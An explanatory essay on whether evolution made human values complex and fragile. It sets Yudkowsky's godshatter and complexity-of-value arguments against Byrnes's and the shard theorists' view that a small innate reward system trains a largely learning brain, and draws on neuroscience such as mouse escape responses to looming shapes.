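# Genetic information limits, lifetime learning, and the argument that evolution made human values complex and fragile

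## Genes, reward and learning: the background to the dispute

Human motives such as the fear of death or love for a friend could come about in two ways. Genes might specify the motive itself, by building circuitry that produces fear at the thought of dying, much as they build a reflex. Or genes might build a brain with simpler rewards and punishments, such as pleasure in sweet food and distress at pain, and a child might learn from experience to fear death or love a friend. Everyone in the dispute accepts that both genes and experience play a part, but they disagree about how much of the motive exists before learning starts and which kinds of motive genes can specify at all.

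Psychologists have long argued about how much of what people value is innate and how much is learned. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have also taken up the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on alignment, argued in 2007 that evolution had left humans with many separate desires (his "godshatter" argument), and early writers on AI risk concluded that human values are complicated and easy to lose. Around 2021 and 2022, several people on AI alignment forums argued that the genome can build only a small innate reward system and that people learn most of what they care about. The main ones are Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI built on the brain's principles safe, and Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, whose account is called shard theory.

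A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates the idea with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person can be said to value the friendship, though no gene specifies friendship. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that the origin of human desires matters to people working on AI because matching an AI's behaviour to human values is easier if they know what those values are, how they arise and how they might change.

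### Genes, neurons and the parts of the brain

DNA is a long chain of paired chemical units called base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, so a genome is like a text written in a four-letter alphabet. A gene is a stretch of this text that cells use as instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. The human genome has about three billion base pairs and roughly 20,000 genes for proteins. Some of the remaining text controls when and where cells switch those genes on.

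A bit is the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question. Each DNA letter is one of four, so specifying it takes two bits (log₂ 4 = 2), and the whole human genome comes to under a gigabyte.

Neurons are the brain cells that carry signals, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron influences another. When a synapse is strong, activity in the first neuron has a large effect on the second. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Most neuroscientists think learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses, though this is still somewhat controversial.

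Five brain regions come up often in the dispute. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and adults depend on it for detailed perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. The striatum lies deep beneath it and helps to select actions and form habits. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, estimates that these two make up about 80% of the brain's volume, using a broad definition of the cortex that includes the hippocampus, which is needed for memory. The cerebellum, under the back of the cortex, is best known for coordinating movement. It makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than half of its neurons, because most of its cells are tiny.

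The hypothalamus and the brainstem are small parts of the brain. The hypothalamus, which is about the size of an almond and sits at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and the release of many hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going and runs reflexes such as vomiting. It also processes sensory signals. Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems* (2026) that signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus, and that taste also has processing centres in both the cortex and the brainstem. Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is useless to the animal until they have learned something, while the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth.

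### Reinforcement learning and random weights

Both sides take their model of learning from computer science. In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that determines the number. In a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. In an animal, the corresponding rule makes sugar on the tongue count as good and a burn count as bad.

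The reward function does not specify how to get the reward. Byrnes points out that the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward signal and the data it receives. He thinks people and squirrels differ for a similar reason. In a deliberately oversimplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two broadly similar cortices learn very different skills.

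*Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of Pope and Turner's programme, describes the process in a baby. The newborn's cortex starts out in a random state, so its actions are random too. Eventually a lollipop lands on the baby's tongue, and the sugar triggers reward circuitry that the genome has fixed in advance. That circuitry does not represent lollipops and works much more crudely, perhaps by strengthening whatever brain activity has just changed. Some of what it strengthens is irrelevant twitching, which fades because it seldom leads to sugar again. But the activity that made the baby reach for a bright red disc does lead to sugar again, so it grows stronger each time.

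A standard textbook rule, temporal-difference learning, puts numbers on this. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from each situation s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, α is the learning rate and γ (between 0 and 1) discounts later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got. Suppose the sight of a red disc starts with a value of 0, the sugar gives a reward of 1, nothing of value follows, and α is 0.1. One lollipop raises the value of the red disc to 0.1, and ten raise it to about 0.65. By then the sight of the disc is itself attractive, although the reward function still responds only to sugar.

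Real brains surely do something more elaborate. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026), Byrnes describes the human brain as running a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In model-based reinforcement learning, the learner also builds a model of the world and uses it to judge plans before acting on them.

The phrase "random state" compares the baby's cortex to an artificial neural network. Such a network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The weights correspond roughly to synapse strengths. Engineers usually set them at random before training, and the network's output is useless at that stage. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the output.

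A neural network that starts with random weights still learns some patterns much more easily than others, because its engineers have already decided how many layers it has, which layers connect to which, and how quickly each part learns. For instance, a network for recognising images typically treats neighbouring pixels as related even before training, though it still has to learn what a cat looks like.

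### Selection and learning within a lifetime

People use the word "training" for two different processes. Natural selection works on genes. Variants that lead their carriers to leave more descendants become common over generations. The feedback is very sparse, amounting to roughly the number of offspring each animal produces in its lifetime. Within-lifetime learning works on a single brain and changes it from moment to moment. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old baby has had about four million waking seconds of experience to learn from. Almost nothing an animal learns enters the DNA it passes on, so its learning is lost when it dies, except for what it has taught others.

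Selection also built the machinery for learning, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the reward function, so it can affect what an animal does without encoding the behaviour anywhere. Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of a bird whose brainstem can judge from birth whether a song sounds right, but which has no inborn instructions for singing one. The young bird tries out noises, its brainstem rates them, and it learns the song of its species by trial and error. Most people would reasonably call that song innate, even though the bird learned every note. For this dispute, it is therefore more useful to ask what the genes specified and what learning then added than to sort behaviours into "nature" and "nurture".

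In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) grants that the genome indirectly specifies the whole adult brain, just as programmers indirectly specify a trained network when they pick the training algorithm and the data. But he doubts direct specification. To directly specify the fear of death, for example, the genome would have to build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, and that triggers fear.

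The same ambiguity affects comparisons with AI. Yudkowsky and other early writers often compared AI training with evolution, which optimised for reproduction and produced creatures that care about other things. Shard theorists compare AI training with a single human life, in which a fixed reward system trains a brain.

### Three meanings of "value"

A good part of the dispute is about the word "value", which its participants use for three different things.

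An *innate drive* is a component of the brain's reward function that explains why some things are attractive or unpleasant in themselves. Hunger and pain depend on innate drives, and according to Byrnes, so do the social instincts. When he writes of innate drives related to altruism, he means circuitry that helps explain why people sometimes find it rewarding to help others, not the dictionary concept of altruism. He does not expect innate circuits to correspond neatly to English words for emotions.

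A *learned desire* is a motive attached to a concept that a person has acquired. Byrnes's example is wanting to get out of debt. No reward circuit represents debt, and the desire comes from a complicated interaction between innate drives and what the person has learned about money. He holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function. This is a claim about what causes desires, so a learned desire could still differ greatly from the drives behind it.

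An *ideal endorsed on reflection* is something a person cares about and, after thinking it over, wants to keep caring about. In the best-known analysis of this kind, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires, and that a desire is fully one's own when a higher-order desire endorses it. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a philosophy paper that develops an alternative, objects that something can be part of who a person is, so that she could not sincerely disown it. The paper still allows that Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires may describe what it is to identify with a desire.

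Shard theorists mostly mean learned desires when they write "values", and Byrnes has complained about this repeatedly. Commenting on the *Shard Theory* overview, he said that "desires" or "preferences" would fit the meaning better, and gave examples of desires people would gladly lose, such as wanting to eat junk food or be cruel. The replies conceded some of this. One listed four possible meanings of "human values": what all humans have in common, the ethical consensus of some group, the principles a particular person would state out loud, and whatever in a person's head actually makes her value things. It said shard theory uses the last meaning. Under that definition, a person can have a "value" against taking COVID tests merely because his last one was positive and he had to isolate for a week or so. The reply accepted that such a broad definition has a real drawback.

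*Human Values ≠ Goodness* also locates human values in what our minds want, but stresses how little we know about those values. People can believe they value something highly and later discover that they hardly value it.

A liking for chocolate shows how far the three meanings differ. The innate drive responds to sugar and fat in the mouth, and would respond in much the same way to sweetened condensed milk. It isn't specific to chocolate, which most of humanity had never tasted until a few centuries ago. The learned desire is for chocolate itself. A child learns that brown squares in foil taste sweet, and the wanting then spreads to the foil, the corner shop and perhaps the grandmother who carries chocolate in her bag. Years later the same person might be diabetic and wish the craving would go away, or might take up chocolate as a serious hobby and be glad to have it. Whether she endorses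 the liking depends on her ideals, and can't be settled by the innate drive or the learned desire.

The claim that people learn most of their values therefore depends on what "values" means. If values are desires for particular things, such as chocolate, the claim is close to a truism, since nobody is born knowing what chocolate is. If they are innate drives, it is false by definition. If they are ideals, the answer depends on how reflection works and what it starts from, which is much harder to say. Even people who agreed on a definition could disagree, above all about how many innate drives there are, how intricate they are, and how tightly they constrain learned desires.

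### Two arguments about the limits of genes

Two arguments support the view that genes specify rather little of human motivation. The capacity argument is that the genome holds too few bits to specify the brain's wiring, so learning must supply most of the brain's content. The inaccessibility argument is that genes cannot wire a motive to a learned concept, because the genome does not determine which neurons will encode it.

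People often conflate the argument from genome capacity with the argument that the genome cannot locate learned concepts, but the two are independent, so refuting one does not refute the other. A genome a million times longer would escape the capacity argument, but the extra length would not help it find the concept of death if children still had to learn that concept and it ended up in different neurons in different people. Conversely, a genome far too short to list the brain's connections could still attach fear to the concept of death if development reliably put the concept in the same place in everyone, because specifying one connection to a known location takes very few bits. Turner himself notes that values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex does not learn from scratch.

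## The view that evolution gave humans many separate values

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in blog posts between 2007 and 2009, and again in a 2011 conference paper. Much of the central essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), is close to what Byrnes and the shard theorists believe. Its claim is more modest than the theory that genes specify everything people care about, including friendship and justice, though readers can easily confuse the two.

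### From one criterion to many rewards

The essay starts with the question of why natural selection did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness, the single criterion by which it favours genes. This fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal gets into later generations, through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. Yet people feel no instinctive disgust at condoms, and they find sex pleasant whether or not it could lead to a baby. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

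An animal that valued only reproduction is conceivable. Yudkowsky says it would eat only because it believed that reproduction required food, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. In such a species, women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until the women themselves became a net burden, and would then kill themselves. Some people object that an animal with no drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky replies that it would eat if it knew this and wanted to reproduce.

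His explanation of why humans turned out differently, and what he concludes from it, comes to five steps:

1. Selection could not give animals the concept of fitness as a goal.
2. It gave them many reward signals instead, each for something that tended to go along with reproduction where their ancestors lived.
3. When brains that could reason and plan appeared, they reasoned about how to get what was already rewarding, and people came to want those things for their own sake.
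4. Human ends are therefore many, and people do not derive them from one another or from a master goal.
5. Nothing in this history gives a reason to expect that a short description would cover them all.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why selection could not install fitness as a goal. The first is that fitness is a hard concept. A sister counts as half because fitness depends on the variations that relatives share within a breeding population, not on overall genetic similarity (by his figure, chimpanzees share 95% of human genes). The second is that an early human who set out to maximise fitness would have failed badly without knowing the main routes to reproductive success, such as trading favours over time, which biologists have understood for a century at most.

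Genes could in principle have supplied this knowledge along with the goal. The other reason is that selection can't redesign a working system all at once. By the time any animal could reason about distant consequences, its ancestors had been learning from rewards for millions of years, and adding reasoning about how to get those rewards was a far smaller change than replacing the rewards. The argument is therefore about how fast selection works, and Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of it might produce real fitness maximisers.

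The rewards had to correlate with reproduction in the long run, but they also had to follow behaviour soon enough for an animal to learn from them. Eating sugary food in autumn may help an animal survive the winter and have young the next summer, but the birth comes far too late to teach it what to eat, while the sweet taste comes within a second or so. In the temporal-difference rule described earlier, even a discount factor γ of 0.999 per second reduces a reward an hour away to under 3% of its value, and one a day away to practically nothing.

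The essay explicitly distinguishes what genes do from what learning does. DNA builds a brain that produces a reward signal for eating fatty food, and it is then "up to the organism to learn which prey animals are tastiest". Yudkowsky mentions chocolate and recordings of Bach among the things people now enjoy, but he never suggests that genes encode a liking for either. The shard theorists gave much the same account some fifteen years later, in their example of the baby with the lollipop.

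The essay is vaguer about how elaborate the innate rewards are. Its list includes eating and building nests, but also helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming strong alliances and arguing persuasively. Yudkowsky does not explain how a circuit built by genes would recognise an important truth, which no sense organ can detect the way receptors on the tongue detect sugar. The circuit might respond to something cruder, such as a puzzling sight that suddenly makes sense. But he also describes human curiosity as a complex adaptation that responds to particular features of problems, which sounds like more than a crude detector.

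The claim that humans have many separate values is the easiest step to accept, because it is mostly a point about psychology. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky observes that people do not derive a parent's love for a child, a child's love for a parent, or the love between a man and a woman from one another or from any other value. Natural selection may explain all of these attachments by one criterion, but a mother does not love her daughter because of it. The observation would still hold if she had learned to love her daughter through some simpler reward. Yudkowsky writes of "a thousand shards of desire", but the number is figurative.

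### From many ends to complex values

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a page on the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's posts, defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that could produce them is long. A long list of values would not be enough to establish this, because some long lists have short descriptions. For example, a one-line program can print every even number up to a million. The page's evolutionary argument is that selection pressures became separate psychological drives, which then operate independently of those pressures, so there is no reason to expect the resulting values to reduce to any one thing. This argument places the burden of proof on those who claim that a simple pattern exists, but it does not rule one out. It would also be much weaker if there were only five or six separate drives.

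Yudkowsky's later article, also called *Complexity of value* (2016), states the thesis as a claim about building AI. He argues that if programmers had to fix an AI's goals permanently, and the AI could learn nothing more about what people want, those goals would have to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do the right thing. The thesis allows that an AI might start from a fairly short instruction if it can ask people questions or infer their wishes from examples.

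Most of the article's support comes from looking at adult values, and very little from evolution. It reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky disputes the idea that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. He argues that giving people a little more freedom may be one way to make them a little happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would find better ways. It would probably eliminate freedom and fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

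He then imagines someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a perfect simulation. The person then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still give a useful intuition. That seems about right, because the dialogue assumes that the questions would keep coming but does not show it.

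The article also gives a mathematical argument against simple theories of value, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce everything to pleasure. Most strings of data cannot be compressed. There are 2^8000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so programs of 990 bytes or less can generate very few of the longer strings. Yudkowsky says that fewer than one in 1,024 would compress to 990 bytes, but ten bytes are 80 bits, so the share is actually less than one in 10^23. The calculation shows that compressible strings are rare among all strings, but human values were not picked at random, so it doesn't show that they are incompressible. The digits of π, for example, look patternless, yet a short program generates them.

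Yudkowsky contrasts human values with factual reasoning. Selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit trees and recognise poisonous snakes, and the resulting brains could later work out general relativity. He attributes this to a simple core of good reasoning, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence, and argues that a mind that gets enough of this core right on ordinary questions will also do well on unfamiliar ones. He thinks values have no such core, so an AI trained to behave well in several kinds of situation may behave badly in a new one.

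He allows that human values might be simple in the strict mathematical sense, because a very small program might pick them out by re-running evolution billions of times until something like humanity appeared. He sets this case aside because the program would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. His thesis is therefore about descriptions that an engineer could acceptably use. A genome raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It may be a compact recipe for a creature with human values, but it only works with a womb, a family and twenty years of growing up.

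*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, the short version of the 2011 paper that Yudkowsky presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence, recommends that AI designers rely on "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". An AI could learn values from people without information about whether those values came from genes or upbringing.

### Why losing one value might be enough

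*Value is Fragile* (2009) adds the claim that an AI could have almost all human values, lack one, and produce a future worth nearly nothing. Complexity alone would be less alarming, because some complex things can lose many of their parts with little harm. A photograph contains millions of pixels, for example, and someone could delete a tenth of them without making the face hard to recognise.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except this one. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. As a made-up example of how large the loss could be, suppose there is room for a million experiences. The best is worth 10, and a million different ones are worth 9 each on average. The mind without boredom repeats the best one and values the result at 10 million. A person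 who thinks each repetition is worth half as much as the last would value that result at less than 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) and the varied future at 9 million.

He describes two further cases. In one, a mind values the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the other, a mind without consciousness makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether the second case is possible.

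The longer version of the 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, compares the problem to a telephone number. Dialling nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits correctly may not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. According to Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he has also applied the comparison to technological progress, to explain how chimpanzees could have much of what abstract science requires and still do almost none of it. A telephone number illustrates fragility well but complexity poorly, since ten digits carry only about 33 bits. Fragility and complexity can each occur without the other, so each thesis needs its own evidence.

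The evidence for fragility is mostly the examples. Yudkowsky says a full defence would take him back through about three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He also claims that only some single losses would ruin everything. A future that lost only its music would keep most of its worth if music simply added to its other goods. Boredom is different because it affects how much every other good is worth when repeated. The examples also assume a mind that controls the whole future and pushes its goals to the limit, whereas a weaker AI missing the same value might only be tedious to interact with.

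*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that an intelligent agent would not necessarily share the human dislike of repetition. Something like boredom may be useful to any agent, because one that never explores will miss better options, but an efficient agent would explore only while it expected the search to help. An AI that wanted paperclips would work hard at first to find better ways of making them, search less as the improvements ran out, and then keep using the best method it had found. Humans want novelty even when it doesn't lead to a better method.

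Readers of that post doubted that humans want quite what Yudkowsky described. One pointed out that people can enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times, and asked whether this was his own idea of boredom rather than the human one. This is a reasonable objection, to some extent, to his definition, which requires an activity to teach new insights. It is a weaker objection to the argument, because few *Mario Kart* players would want to repeat one identical race for a billion years.

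### What came from evolutionary psychology

None of this requires genes to contain abstract values. But elsewhere Yudkowsky relied on a richer picture of human nature from evolutionary psychology, especially the school of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They regard the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a particular problem. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) describe mapping a universal human nature as the field's first long-term scientific goal.

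Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, base their argument for a universal human nature on how genes are inherited. A complex adaptation needs many genes, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If an adaptation needs six genes and each is present in 10% of the population, only one individual in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. He concludes that complex adaptations in a sexual species must be universal, apart from differences between the sexes, and that this applies to the brain too.

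One commenter replied that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm in the rest. Others noted that selection can preserve several variants if each does best when rare, and one suggested that personality types persist this way. These objections make the rule less strict, but they don't explain how a large set of interdependent genes could stay together if most people lacked several of them.

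The argument shows that nearly everyone will have a complex piece of mental machinery if it is genetic, but its weak point as an account of where values come from is that it doesn't show that whatever everyone has is genetic. Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known society, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. But people everywhere also know that fire burns, and they could all have learned that. His best evidence is that joy, fear, anger and other emotions go with the same facial expressions in every known culture. The expressions seem fairly arbitrary, so it is hard to see how separate societies would all have settled on them by learning. He infers that the emotions themselves depend on even more complex neural wiring than the expressions do. That may be true, but even if the capacity for anger is inborn, people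 could still learn what to be angry about.

Yudkowsky used the same idea to warn against treating AI as human. He complains that film-makers show AIs that stay calm until someone puts them under enough stress, then become angry with the usual human expression. If anger depends on machinery that evolved in humans, there is no reason for an AI to have that machinery unless somebody builds it in. The warning applies even if the machinery is small, because an AI could still lack it.

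The strongest claims about innate content come in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue about how a process as cruel as natural selection could produce love. One speaker refers to a "friendship adaptation" and holds that selection among hunter-gatherers shaped romance, honour and even true altruism. Asked to explain Gandhi, the same speaker appeals to "hardwired intuitions like fairness, a concept of duty, pain aversion, empathy". Pain aversion is uncontroversial, but a hardwired concept of duty is harder to defend because duty is abstract and nobody has described a sense organ or reflex that would detect it.

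Even in this account, no gene contains the principle that one should not hurt people. Gandhi reaches it by arguing from his intuitions, with a preference for simple rules and perhaps the influence of ideas that spread through culture. The other speaker objects that an account like this could explain any human behaviour, which seems fair. Yudkowsky also did not always assume such rich innate content. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he expects the brain's actual boredom circuitry to respond to "sensory-level definitions" of things like repetition and surprise, the kind of circuit Byrnes would put in the brainstem.

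### Where a limit on genetic information would matter

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people don't pursue fitness would be stronger if the genome had room for only a few dozen simple reward circuits, far fewer than his rough ceiling of 25 megabytes would allow. There would be even less room for the concept of fitness and the library of strategies to go with it. His account of planning would not change, because brains can reason about how to get a few rewards just as they can about how to get many.

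If people had only a few dozen innate reward circuits, these could cover sweetness, pain, warmth and perhaps the sight of a smiling face. They could hardly include separate detectors for strong alliances and persuasive arguments, let alone a concept of duty, so people would have to learn those motives. This would weaken the evolutionary argument that human values are complex, because a few dozen drives might have a fairly short description.

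Adult values could still be complex, because a limit on the genome restricts only what genes contribute. People also take in an enormous amount of information from their parents, their language and their experiences. Frankena's list describes what adults value, whether they inherited those values or learned them. The claim that values are fragile depends even less on genetics, since a future without boredom would be equally dull whether children inherit boredom or learn it.

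The inaccessibility argument would allow any number of innate rewards, as long as each responds to something a newborn's brain can already detect. But it would rule out an innate reward for discovering important truths if children have to learn to recognise those truths.

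## The view that a small innate system trains a large learning brain

Steven Byrnes thinks people have a great many innate drives, all of them in less than a tenth of the brain. He thinks the rest of the brain starts out useless and has to learn from rewards that the small innate part supplies. He set this out in a series of posts in 2022 and last revised them in January 2026.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, had already argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that people acquire nearly all their mental abilities through general-purpose learning. In October 2019 Byrnes wrote about a "blank-slate neocortex" and how instincts could refer to anything it had learned. (The neocortex is the evolutionarily newer part of the cortex and makes up most of it in humans.) By 2022 he was arguing that "blank slate" was the wrong phrase.

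### What learning from scratch means

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes compares a part of the brain that learns from scratch to an empty flash drive or to the hippocampus. Such a part does no better than chance at first. Recalling memories is very useful, but only once an animal has some. He also thinks of the cortex as a memory system in this sense, though a far more elaborate one than a flash drive. He adds that "useless at birth" is a simplification, because a fetus can already learn from sounds and its own movements.

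Genes still specify a lot about the cortex. They specify its learning rules, which determine when a connection between neurons changes, and its rules for computing an output from the current input and what it has stored. They also specify the large-scale wiring, meaning which regions connect to each other and to the rest of the brain. And they set the cortex's hyperparameters, the engineering term for a learning algorithm's settings, such as how fast each region learns. These settings can change as a child grows, or from moment to moment when chemicals such as acetylcholine reach the cortex.

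A cortex that learns from scratch does not have to be simple. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch, though he believes the real one is fairly uniform. His hypothesis is about whether the cortex is useful before it learns, so it implies little about how much genetic information goes into building it.

He also does not side with nurture against nature. What a brain region learns need not come from the outside world. A baby learns to control its own limbs, for instance, and the young bird in the earlier example learns its song from its brainstem's ratings. Byrnes expects evolved behaviour that precedes all learning to come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which do not learn from scratch.

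Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, the general term for lasting changes in the brain. Almost any system that does anything complicated has some quantities that change. A video game keeps track of the player's health, for example, but nobody would say that it learns to play. Byrnes gives three similar cases:

- A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, so it works roughly like a counter.
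- A circuit in the rat hypothalamus raises the animal's baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages.
- The superior colliculus, the visual structure in the brainstem, keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements lined up. Byrnes guesses that this might take only eight adjustable numbers.

He calls these "idiosyncratic mutable variables". A larger neural network will usually learn more than a small one, but it is unclear what a larger fight counter would do. He accepts that there could be cases in between, but says the real examples he has come across fall clearly on one side or the other. Because of this distinction, experiments that show the hypothalamus changing with experience do not refute his hypothesis. To refute it, a critic would have to find many adjustable connections there that pick up arbitrary patterns.

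### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. They include the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the cerebellum and much of the amygdala. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the first version of the series, he put 96% of the brain's volume in the Learning Subsystem. In July 2024 he lowered this to "more than 90%" after removing the thalamus and the pallidum from that subsystem. He now regards parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem.

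In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the telencephalon's share of the brain across species. The telencephalon, which is roughly the cortex and striatum together, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 77% in some parrots, but only 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible, intelligent behaviour requires a very large Learning Subsystem.

Volume is a poor guide to how much genes specify, though. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on similar ideas since 2016, cites their result in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The finding is what one would expect if evolution had built many specialised circuits in those regions and a more repetitive structure in the cortex. It is weaker evidence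 about rewards in particular, because the same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which probably need specialised cells too.

Byrnes describes the contents of the Steering Subsystem with a programmer's term, "business logic", meaning code that carries out specific real-world requirements. His example is tax software that attaches a certain form if the company is in California or Texas. Nobody could derive that rule from a general principle, so a programmer has to write it in. Byrnes thinks each species has its own collection of such rules. People get goosebumps when they are cold, and vomiting requires particular muscles and hormones. In an underfed animal, the hypothalamus produces hunger, makes food more rewarding, slows growth, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

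Some of these rules act directly on the body, and others send training signals to the Learning Subsystem. The most important of these signals is reward, which he also uses in his comparison of people with squirrels.

Byrnes thinks general intelligence requires only a few of the human drives. One is probably curiosity, at least early in life, when a learner does not yet know that information is useful. An adult could seek information because it has helped before, much as Yudkowsky expected an efficient agent to explore only while exploring was useful. Another may be a tendency to attend to faces and speech, because a mind with only curiosity might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. Byrnes thinks intelligence does not depend on the larger group of remaining drives, which includes social instincts, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders. His evidence is that some people who lack many of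 the usual social instincts can still understand science and make elaborate plans. He concludes that AI developers could leave those drives out or add ones that no animal has.

Byrnes thinks both subsystems are ancient. Even fruit flies seem to have something like them, since their smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which he associates with innate reactions. His division resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, in which a "lizard brain" sits under two newer layers. He thinks that theory is wrong, partly because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had the precursors of all three layers.

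### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

Byrnes argues that the brainstem's visual system is useful even if the visual cortex can learn to recognise anything. Some neuroscientists have called this second system clumsy design because it seems redundant. Byrnes explains its purpose with the example of a mouse and a hawk.

A hawk overhead looks like a dark shape that quickly gets bigger. A mouse can't learn to run from it by trial and error, because the first error may kill the mouse. The mouse therefore needs a circuit, built before it ever meets a hawk, that makes it run when it sees the growing shape. That circuit can't start in the visual cortex if the visual cortex learns from scratch. Some cortical neurons might learn to respond to growing dark shapes, but the genome doesn't determine whether any do, or which ones. Genes can connect the escape circuit only to a detector whose location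 they also determine, and Byrnes places that detector in the superior colliculus.

The mouse also needs the cortex, because many useful patterns are too specific for evolution to have produced detectors for them. For example, a mouse may be able to work out where it is from the smell of one particular tree, but its genes could not have prepared it for that tree.

Yilmaz and Meister (2013) tested the mouse's reaction directly in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*. They put mice one at a time into a box 48 centimetres square, with a monitor covering most of the ceiling and a small shelter in one corner. After ten minutes under a plain grey screen, a black disc appeared directly overhead 15 times. Each time, it grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second and stayed at that size for another quarter of a second.

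In the main group of ten mice, most ran to the shelter and the others froze. The first time they saw the disc, three of the ten started running in under a quarter of a second, before it had reached its full size.

The reaction was also very specific. A group of ten mice saw three other displays before the black disc: a white disc that grew, a disc of constant size that darkened, and a white disc that shrank, which has dark edges moving inwards. None of these made any mouse run within a second. A black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect either. In another group, mice fled within a second only when the disc expanded at 35 degrees per second. They reacted more slowly to a disc ten times as fast and not at all to one a tenth as fast. A moving pattern in the background made quick escapes rarer.

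Later studies found the same behaviour. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023) reports that mice ran for shelter in 42 of 56 trials (75%) with the disc overhead, typically after about half a second. With the disc at the side, they ran in only 36 of 68 trials (53%) and took nearly two seconds to start. This difference makes sense if the circuit evolved to deal with birds.

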